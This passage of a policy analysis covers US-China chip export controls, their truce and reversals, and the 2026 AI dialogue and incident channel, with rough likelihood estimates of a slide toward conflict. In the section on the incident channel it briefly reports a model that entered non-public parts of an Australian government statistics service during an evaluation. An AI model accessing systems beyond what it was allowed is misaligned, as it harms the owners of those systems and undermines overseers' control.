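| December 2024 | US widens controls on chipmaking equipment and adds memory for AI chips | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US the next day, then suspends the ban in November 2025 |
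| January 2025 | US AI Diffusion Rule | US announces in May that it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths, two days after new US tariffs | Still in force |
| April 2025 | US requires licences for the H20 | US reverses course in July |
| May 2025 | US restricts chip-design software | US lifts the restriction in July, after a deal on rare earths |
| September 2025 | US affiliates rule | China announces sweeping rare-earth controls ten days later, and both sides suspend their measures in November |
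| January 2026 | US eases licensing of the H200 | Nvidia has stopped shipments by mid-November |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access to chips | China protests the next day |

The intervals between measures are hard to interpret, because a measure that follows another is not always a reply to it. China's graphite licensing came three days after the American rule of October 2023, but ministries rarely draft such a scheme that quickly, and Beijing was also in a dispute with the European Union over electric cars. Rapid responses more likely show that Beijing keeps measures ready for use.

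### The clash and truce of 2025

A count of published rules can miss a lot, as the case of Nvidia's H20 chip shows. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the chip would need a licence. The public found out when Nvidia warned investors that it expected a charge of about $5.5 billion. In July US officials promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, again without a published rule.

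The most serious exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the affiliates rule. On 9 October China widened the rare-earth controls it had introduced in April, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes. The controls applied for the first time to products made outside China with Chinese rare earths, a method Washington had long used for chips. President Donald Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and they agreed a truce. A notice from BIS (2025) suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for the same period.

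The dispute thus went from new rule to mutual suspension in six weeks. The broad control, quick retaliation and public threat from a president in the first two weeks turned out to be moves in a negotiation, though they looked very alarming at the time.

China continued to retaliate during the truce. It kept its April licensing requirements for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for missiles and electric cars. In June 2026 it placed ten American firms under export controls, according to China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026). In August it tightened controls on drone parts and penalised several more American organisations. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents these steps as a response to American restrictions on products from cotton to robots;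 chips were not at issue, and the truce survived.

Washington relaxed its own chip controls during the same period. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. One condition capped total shipments of a product to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

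### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In early November 2026, both governments had to decide whether to renew the truce. On 9 November, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The same day, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to the same date, and also extended its suspension of restrictions on 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry linking the latter extension to the latest round of trade talks.

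A week later, on 16 November, BIS filed a major new rule. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is aimed at that gap. It has four main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
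- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required reports reach BIS.
- Chip designers in places subject to the licence requirement have fewer ways to convince a foreign factory that their product is not a restricted AI chip.
- BIS formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule.

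The first part applies above 12 million units of TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s, whereas developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

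The press release is dated 15 November and the filing 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held a cordial meeting in Shenzhen. The gap between the rule and the summit is four days, three days or none, depending on which date is used. The filing date is the most useful for measuring the gap because Beijing could first read the text then.

The rule's authorship was also odd. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White House, had written the rule and directed the work. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The White House may have made a strategic decision to press China harder. But Scott Bessent,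 the Treasury secretary, had also led the American side in the 2025 trade talks, and it would be strange for him to undermine the truce he had negotiated a week after renewing it.

Domestic politics provides a simpler explanation. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for passing chips to China. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The Democrats had also just won the midterm elections, and the administration could expect hard questions from Congress. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January. These pressures were probably enough to produce the rule that month, although they do not explain every provision in it.

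China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Ministry named no measure and set no date, so it could easily drop the threat.

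China's decision a week later is more informative. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China had imposed that ban in 2024, one day after an American chip rule. Reviving it was the obvious way to answer another chip rule, and Beijing could have done so simply by letting the suspension expire. China may have promised the extension before the new rule appeared, but if so, it kept the promise despite the provocation. A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in place.

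Meanwhile, on 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. On the 29th Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that controls would tighten further if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Tao (2026) reported this the next day in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, citing only the protest of 17 November as Beijing's official response. Two weeks is longer than Beijing took to retaliate in 2023, 2024 or 2025, but too short to conclude that China will not retaliate.

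Sales of licensed chips also stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of H200-family chips in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. The halt might reflect American pressure, Chinese pressure or the company's own caution during a scandal. It may affect trade as much as a new rule would, but no government has announced it as a control.

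### Two paths for the compute gap

The same controls can lead to very different balances of computing power, depending on how strictly Washington enforces them and how well China makes its own chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the AI computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump bargains and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the administration and Congress cut off remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the H200 licences.

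| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks a "muddled path" is more likely than either outcome, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing itself. That forecast fits the record since 2022 well.

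These estimates measure computing power and not the risk of war directly, but they help to show who might come to see waiting as dangerous. Under strict enforcement with slow Chinese production, Beijing would see the American lead grow to 17 times during years in which some American companies expect AI to start building its own successors. Under bargaining with fast production, the lead would shrink to 3 times, and Americans who favour preventive action would feel more strongly than Beijing that time to act was running out. A change in controls can therefore reduce one side's fear while increasing the other's. Chinese production also matters as much as policy in these estimates. A lead of 5 times could result from strict controls that failed to hold China back or from a deal that kept it dependent.

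### Whether sanctions precede military disputes

Political scientists have compared many countries to see whether economic pressure tends to come before force. *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (2007), by David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher, is the best-known study. It tested whether a militarised dispute between two states was more likely once one had imposed sanctions on the other, using yearly data on pairs of states over several decades after the Second World War. A militarised dispute is any threat, display or use of military force between governments, including war.

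Lektzian and Sprecher found that disputes were significantly more likely after sanctions, and that the danger was greater when the state imposing them was a democracy. An often-quoted figure from the study is that conflict becomes up to six times more likely. Their explanation draws on Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. A democratic leader who has publicly imposed sanctions suffers politically for backing down, so if the sanctions fail, the leader is under pressure to do something stronger.

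A sixfold difference in military disputes between pairs of countries with and without sanctions almost certainly doesn't mean that each new control on China multiplies the risk by six. Governments impose sanctions mostly on states with which they already have bad relations, and those are also the states they are most likely to fight. An invented example shows that this selection effect alone can produce a difference nearly that large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of countries are hostile, and that sanctions are in place between half of the hostile pairs and 1% of the friendly ones. Each year, 10% of hostile pairs and 1% of friendly pairs have a military dispute, with or without sanctions. Disputes then occur in 8.6% of the pairs with sanctions and 1.5% of those without, a nearly sixfold difference, even though sanctions have no effect within either group.

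Researchers usually try to correct for this by accounting for distance, alliances, military power and similar factors. But they have no direct measure of hostility, so some of the bias probably remains. More importantly for anyone watching the United States and China, the hostility is already known, so news of another export control does not move the pair from the friendly group to the hostile one.

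Sanctions that take effect fall disproportionately on targets that are unlikely to concede. Daniel Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are quicker to sanction adversaries because they expect more conflicts with them, and that adversaries concede less because they fear looking weak in the next dispute. Targets willing to concede often do so when threatened, before any sanction begins.

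Later research makes even the direction of the effect less certain. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017), by Daniel McCormack and Henry Pascoe, formally models a state whose rival is growing stronger. If the state can slow the rival's growth with sanctions, it has less reason to attack while it is still ahead. Chip controls fit this model better than they fit most sanctions research, because their main purpose is to deny China a capability, whatever Beijing does in return. If the model applies, tight and effective controls might lower the risk of an American preventive attack, and that risk would rise if officials decided the controls had failed. However, the model covers only the motives of the state imposing sanctions, and the sanctioned state may have its own reasons to attack.

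### Trade expectations

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on what leaders expect. Liberals usually argue that trade keeps peace because war would interrupt it, while realists reply that it makes states dependent and tempts them to seize what they need. Copeland thinks either can be right. Dependence gives leaders a reason for peace if they think trade will continue, but a reason to fight before they grow weaker if they expect to lose vital goods.

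A simplified version of the argument fits on one line:

value of peace = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Here p is the leaders' estimate of the chance that trade will continue, B is the benefit of having it, and C is the cost of losing it once the economy relies on it. Suppose B is 10 and C is 30. If p is 90%, peace is worth 6. If p falls to 50%, peace is worth −10, even though no shipments have stopped. Leaders would still compare that with the value of war, which is usually much lower.

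Copeland tested the theory on forty episodes of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that economic expectations played a substantial part in about thirty of them. Japan in 1941 is a central example. Copeland also describes a dilemma for the state that holds the goods, because restricting trade slows the rival's growth but convinces the rival that worse is coming.

The evidence is what leaders wrote and said in private, which takes judgement to interpret and often decades to become available. Nobody outside Beijing knows the present value of p. Stockpiling and spending on domestic production are public clues, but a government might do both out of caution. Spending on domestic production also lowers C over time, so a country that becomes self-sufficient because it is pessimistic about trade has less reason to fight over it.

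Withholding chips is also less dangerous than withholding oil. A navy burns its oil reserves, and Japan's leaders could calculate when theirs would run out. A data centre full of older chips keeps working, though it falls behind those with newer ones. China also couldn't easily seize a replacement supply, because Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers and would probably stop working if China invaded. Rented computing is more like oil in one respect, because an outside government can try to cut it off by a particular date. The November rule sets a February deadline, but a data centre that misses it faces future export restrictions rather than an immediate shutdown, and Chinese firms would still have their computing power at home.

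### Retaliation and reversal as tests

The record since 2022 supports only part of a common reading of export controls. On that reading, a control that is bargained over or goes unanswered belongs to managed rivalry, while one that is irreversible and provokes retaliation points to a slide toward conflict.

Quick Chinese retaliation has been too common to distinguish managed rivalry from a slide toward conflict. The United States published six main rounds of tighter export controls from October 2022 to November 2026 (counting the two rules of January 2025 as one round), and China took economic countermeasures within two weeks of three of them. Adding one imaginary case with quick retaliation and one without, a standard correction for small samples, puts the probability of quick retaliation in a managed rivalry at 4 in 8, or 50%. Even if China were certain to retaliate quickly during a slide,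 quick retaliation would be only twice as likely then as in a managed rivalry, a likelihood ratio of 2.

New controls on their own are even weaker evidence of a slide toward conflict. Washington issued at least one major tightening in each of the five calendar years. With the same correction, the probability of a major tightening in a managed year is 6 in 7, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.2. Both results assume that the rivalry was managed throughout, and the real ratios are probably lower.

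A lack of Chinese retaliation is not very reassuring. Japan had no economic weapon to match the American oil embargo, and its most important response was a military attack. China does have such weapons, so its restraint in November 2026 is more reassuring than Japan's would have been. But China might be waiting for the truce to expire, or it might think that American controls help its own chip industry.

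Reversibility is a more useful signpost, if it means that a government still offers to suspend a control in exchange for something. Almost all of these measures are reversible in law, since BIS can suspend a rule with a notice a few pages long. By the test of what governments offer, the affiliates rule has been a bargaining chip from the start. The original chip controls of 2022 have been much more durable. Yet four years passed without a war and Washington relaxed part of them for the H200, so a lasting control may simply be a settled feature of the rivalry.

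Faking a tough chip policy is fairly expensive, since the lost sales can run to billions of dollars a quarter, but companies bear most of that cost. The time between controls and war varies so much that it is almost useless for planning. War followed the 1941 oil embargo on Japan within about four months, but has not followed more than four years of chip controls.

Three specific events would deserve more attention than another rule. The first is one side cutting off something the other can neither replace nor do without for long, especially if the other's stocks would run out by a known date. The second is a move from licences to force, such as stopping ships to search for chips or minerals. The third is both sides ending their mutual suspensions and bringing back their 2025 controls, with neither proposing talks or terms for lifting them.

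The third can be checked soon. The suspensions of the affiliates rule and of China's October 2025 controls end on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the mineral ban ends on the 27th. Another short extension would be ordinary. If all the suspensions lapsed and a month passed without a meeting or an offer, a reasonable guess for the likelihood ratio would be about 3, which would raise an estimate from 5% to 14%. A lapse followed by a new deal within weeks would resemble the autumn of 2025.

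## Whether official AI talks continue

The officials who negotiated the trade truce also took charge of talks on AI in 2026. In September the two governments promised a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for either to alert the other to a serious AI incident. Whether these talks continue or are suspended would not be enough to show whether the rivalry is managed or moving toward war. More than two years passed between the first formal AI talks and the next without a war, and China broke off or refused other security contacts in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

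### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024–26

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American team, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides published separate accounts and set no date for another meeting.

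Biden and Xi reached the main agreement of that period themselves, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and American officials had publicly urged China to match it, so China's agreement was new. The commitment was also easy to make, since no inspection could confirm it and neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide.

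Formal AI talks did not resume until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. The gap covered the last months of Biden's term, the 2025 trade clash and most of a year of truce, so the absence of talks does not closely match the danger of war. The change of president and the new administration's dislike of international AI rules are enough to explain much of the gap.

Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' official accounts of the summit and finds that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu calls the result "a mutually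 useful ambiguity", which also describes much of what followed on AI.

The talks also moved to different officials. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Geneva round was conducted as diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas trade negotiators mainly coordinated the restart. Because the trade teams already met often, the change gave the AI talks a reliable timetable. It also tied them to bargaining over chips, and a collapse of the trade talks could now end the AI talks even if neither government had changed its position on AI.

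### The September agreement in two versions

The next round took place in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on Sunday 20 September, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. It was part of the eighth round of those consultations. Anyone counting AI talks therefore has to decide whether a session inside a trade negotiation is a separate round, and whether "first" excludes the earlier Geneva talks.

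Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced the emergency line before Beijing did. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm it, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). That morning Trump wrote that the technology would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reports. Two days later both governments confirmed a dialogue and a channel, in slightly different words:

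| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "round" in November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| International rules | Dialogue must not drift toward global governance | The United Nations should be the main forum |

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese wording.

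Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. If the term replaces "AI" in American documents, both names refer to the same talks. If American officials later reserve it for the most powerful systems, Beijing could expect a warning about an accident with a less powerful model while Washington saw no reason to send one.

The governments also disagree about what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China was giving up its preference for broad international rules, since the new arrangement looked closer to the narrower American approach. The spokesman,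 Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum and said China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The two sides can maintain a limited safety channel without settling these old disagreements.

### Whether the November round took place

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. But neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of AI officials by 5 December. Whether they kept the September promise depends on which version of it an observer uses.

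Under the American version, the leaders' conversation could count as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had already suggested in September that the phrase referred to the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent encouraged that reading on 10 November by presenting Shenzhen as the place to advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

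The "round" in the Chinese version sounds more like a meeting of officials with an agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for one. The Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for more communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a round of the dialogue or the incident channel. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November.

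*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that China's Commerce Ministry announced it on the 19th. Because Beijing was willing to publicise a routine video call that week, its silence about a round of AI talks makes it less likely that one took place, although officials may have met privately or discussed AI on the sidelines of the summit.

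The summit was warm. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two talked for about an hour. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Contact between the leaders continued, but the public record shows no progress among the officials who would have to define those guardrails.

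The best entry in a chronology would be "leaders discussed AI; no working round announced". The missing round is weak evidence of a slide toward conflict. Even if a missed round were 1.5 times as likely during such a slide as under managed rivalry, it would raise a 5% estimate of a slide only to about 7%. A round held on time would not have been very reassuring either, because Japanese and American diplomats kept meeting in 1941 while Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii.

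### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. This would be useful if, for example, an AI system broke into foreign computers during a test and the country that owns them thought the other government had ordered an attack.

Something like the first half of this has already happened. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same model had entered a Chinese health ministry's network, the Chinese government would have wanted to know quickly whether it was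 an accident, and Washington would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing.

EconoTimes found no public answer on who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify, or what either side must do after an alert.

Treasury and trade officials negotiated the line, but they do not run AI laboratories or command armed forces, so they would have to pass an alert on to people who understood it. An American company would also have to tell its own government first. On the Chinese side, an official who receives an unexpected warning at night may need a superior's permission to reply. If the channel has no permanent staff with authority to answer, officials could spend the first hours of an incident finding the right person.

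There is also no published threshold for reporting AI incidents. At the September talks, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. That leaves out many accidents whose seriousness is unclear at first, which are the ones most open to misunderstanding. With a low threshold, however, the other side would get frequent alerts about minor faults and learn to ignore them. A low threshold would also expose weaknesses in a country's best models to its main competitor.

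A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers an example of more precise terms, with both a threshold and a required response. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. An AI equivalent might require the developer's government to shut the model down and give the other side enough information to find and remove it.

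That information would also make the warning more believable. A government that had ordered an attack could still call it an accident, so the message alone is weak evidence. It would be far less likely to hand over the addresses, stolen passwords and copies of code that let the victim stop the operation. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so a technical event could look like an attack.

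### What China's suspensions meant, 2022–24

No government has yet publicly suspended the AI dialogue, so the best evidence about what a suspension would mean comes from military and nuclear talks.

| Trigger | What China stopped or refused | How long the break lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan, August 2022 | Talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea; also climate talks and four kinds of law-enforcement cooperation | About 3 months for climate; 17 for defence policy; 20 for safety at sea; 25 for commanders |
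| US shoots down a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | A call between defence chiefs | 14 months until the defence chiefs next held talks |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Arms-control and non-proliferation talks, after a single round | Still suspended when Biden left office in January 2025 |

Beijing broke off contacts in August 2022 to punish Washington for a senior American politician's visit to Taiwan. It regards such visits as support for the island's independence, and it cancelled contacts that it believed Washington valued more than China did. The two defence chiefs still met in Cambodia that November, but lower-level military talks remained cancelled. China also suspended cooperation on narcotics and on the return of illegal immigrants, and four years later, in Shenzhen, Xi listed both among the relationship's successes.

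The balloon case is more worrying because it involved a live incident. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down the balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its Defence Ministry later said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Washington had itself postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing on 3 February. Yet Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later. Beijing had refused the call as a protest while keeping a diplomatic route open.

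China suspended the arms-control talks in July 2024 to discourage arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not stop progress even on nuclear questions, since the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons came four months later. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

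Two of these breaks were protests over Taiwan, and the other was a protest over the use of force against a Chinese aircraft. None was a sign that China wanted to fight, and none was followed by a war. China protests this way because suspending talks is visible, requires little sacrifice and is easy to reverse. That makes suspension convenient for diplomats but weak evidence of China's intentions.

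A rough count gives the same result. China suspended or refused an important security contact in three of the five calendar years from 2022 to 2026. If we add one imaginary year with a break and one without, as for the export controls, the probability of a break in a managed year is 4 in 7, or 57%. Even if a break were certain during a slide, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.75, which would raise the estimated probability of a slide from 5% to about 8%. The figure is only a guide, because the count gives a cancelled series of meetings the same weight as one refused call.

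Suspending talks can make an accident harder to manage, even when the government that ordered the suspension has no hostile plan. When China suspended the military talks in 2022, its pilots were already making dangerous approaches to American aircraft. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions in the two years to autumn 2023. Without the safety meetings, the two militaries had fewer chances to discuss these encounters.

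### A scheduled meeting and a call in a crisis

Official talks can produce a hotline that nobody answers. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. In 2008 the United States and China agreed on a direct telephone link between their defence ministries. But in 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained that calls on such lines had rung in empty rooms.

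Other calls have gone through, even when relations were very poor. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence reports had convinced American officials that China feared an attack, and that he had called to assure Li that none was coming.

The two armed forces have since tried again to improve such contacts. At the September 2026 summit, the two countries agreed to set up the AI channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI incident that looked like a cyberattack on a military network would probably involve the military lines as well as the AI channel Bessent negotiated. A working AI channel might not be enough if a trade official received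 the alert and a general had to decide whether to retaliate.

Official talks can lapse without a formal break, as earlier ones on hacking did. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed to regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline for urgent cases. Ministers held three rounds by December 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced these talks with a new forum, which met only once. The meetings stopped after new officials took over and priorities changed, not because of a crisis over Taiwan. The AI dialogue could end the same way, especially after a change of president or if Bessent left the Treasury.

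### The case that talks reduce risk, and the case that they only accompany good relations

Supporters of talks argue that they can help keep accidents and misunderstandings from escalating. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to explain that American aircraft heading toward the area were going to investigate the attack. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war. An alert about an AI incident would help prevent similar misunderstandings, and might be even more useful, because tracing a computer intrusion usually takes far longer than identifying an aircraft.

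Regular meetings can help before any crisis begins. Officials who have discussed how each country tests its models know whom to call and what an alert is likely to mean. They may also be less likely to assume the worst about a system they have heard described. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these. Analysts told CBS that the working groups set up in September could help keep disputes from escalating.

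Sceptics reply that governments meet when relations are already improving, so the meetings get credit for improvements they did not cause. The AI talks fit this account well, since they resumed during a trade truce, under the officials who had negotiated it, and their main events coincided with three friendly summits. American officials reported that dangerous interceptions by Chinese aircraft had become much rarer around the time of the November 2023 summit, before most of the suspended military talks had restarted. A political decision in Beijing to improve relations would explain both the safer flying and the return to talks.

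Many Chinese strategists also object that crisis channels work like seat belts for a reckless driver, because they let American ships and aircraft operate close to China at less risk. If Beijing applies the same reasoning to AI, it may see an incident line as protection for American companies that release powerful models too quickly. It might then want rules about what developers must do before release, as well as warnings afterwards. Abiri makes a related point in Caixin, where he welcomes the incident channel as a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong.

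The two cases are easiest to tell apart when relations are bad. If talks merely accompany good relations, they should stop when Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan or Beijing imposes a painful mineral ban. If they reduce risk independently, officials should still use them then, and some incident should end better as a result. The calls of 1967 and 2020–21 show that this is possible, but the refused call of 2023 shows that neither side can count on it. Milley's calls are hard to assess because the intelligence about Chinese fears is secret and nobody can tell what China would have done without the calls.

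The sceptics' case about the AI dialogue is stronger so far, because the dialogue has not faced a serious test. The chip rule that BIS filed on 16 November came close, and the leaders still met three days later, but both had strong reasons to want a good summit. Until the dialogue survives a harder test, an observer should treat good news from it and from the trade truce as largely the same piece of evidence.

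### Measures of substance

The number of announced meetings is easy to collect but says little about the risk. Before the September summit the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged readers to judge it by whether China carried out earlier commitments and whether Washington kept its leverage, and not by the number of agreements. Heritage was mainly concerned with American advantage, but its preference for results over announcements applies equally well to safety. Several things would show whether the AI talks are more than a courtesy:

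- Technical staff attend. Engineers who test models can discuss methods that trade negotiators cannot. Sending them also costs more, because they may reveal how well their country can detect dangerous behaviour.
- The governments exercise the line. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour. A published date for a joint drill, with the time it took to get an answer, would be much better evidence than another promise to build the channel.
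- Someone reports an incident. The useful details are how long the alert took to arrive, whether the other side replied, and what both did next.
- A round goes ahead at a bad time, such as the month after an arms sale to Taiwan or a major new chip control.

Public data on all these measures may be incomplete. A government may keep a drill secret and is even more likely to hide an accident involving its best models. If no incidents are reported, it could be that none occurred, that the threshold was too high, or that officials used the channel privately. Visible use of the channel would therefore be good news, but a lack of visible use is only mild evidence that it does not work. A sharp rise in alerts could reflect more dangerous AI or more honest reporting, and a hostile government could use false accident reports as cover for sabotage.

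A reasonable deadline for judging the talks is 31 March 2027. If by then neither government has announced a round with technical officials present, named the office that answers the incident line, or confirmed a test of the line, that would suggest the September agreement was mostly for show. It would be only weak evidence that war was closer, because the previous gap in talks lasted 28 months. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which gives them an early chance to set a date for the next round.

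A more serious sign would be no reply on any channel during a live incident. For example, an AI system might damage an important network, one government might blame the other, and messages through the defence line, the AI channel, the trade negotiators and the embassies might all go unanswered for several days. None of the breaks from 2022 to 2024 went that far, so the 57% figure for ordinary suspensions would not apply. In February 2023, China refused one call but sent its top diplomat to a meeting two weeks later. A likelihood ratio of about 5 is a defensible guess for the more serious case, and would raise an estimate from 5% to about 21%. The warning might come only days before any use of force, and the public might not learn of the unanswered messages until the crisis had ended.

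## Military exercises around Taiwan

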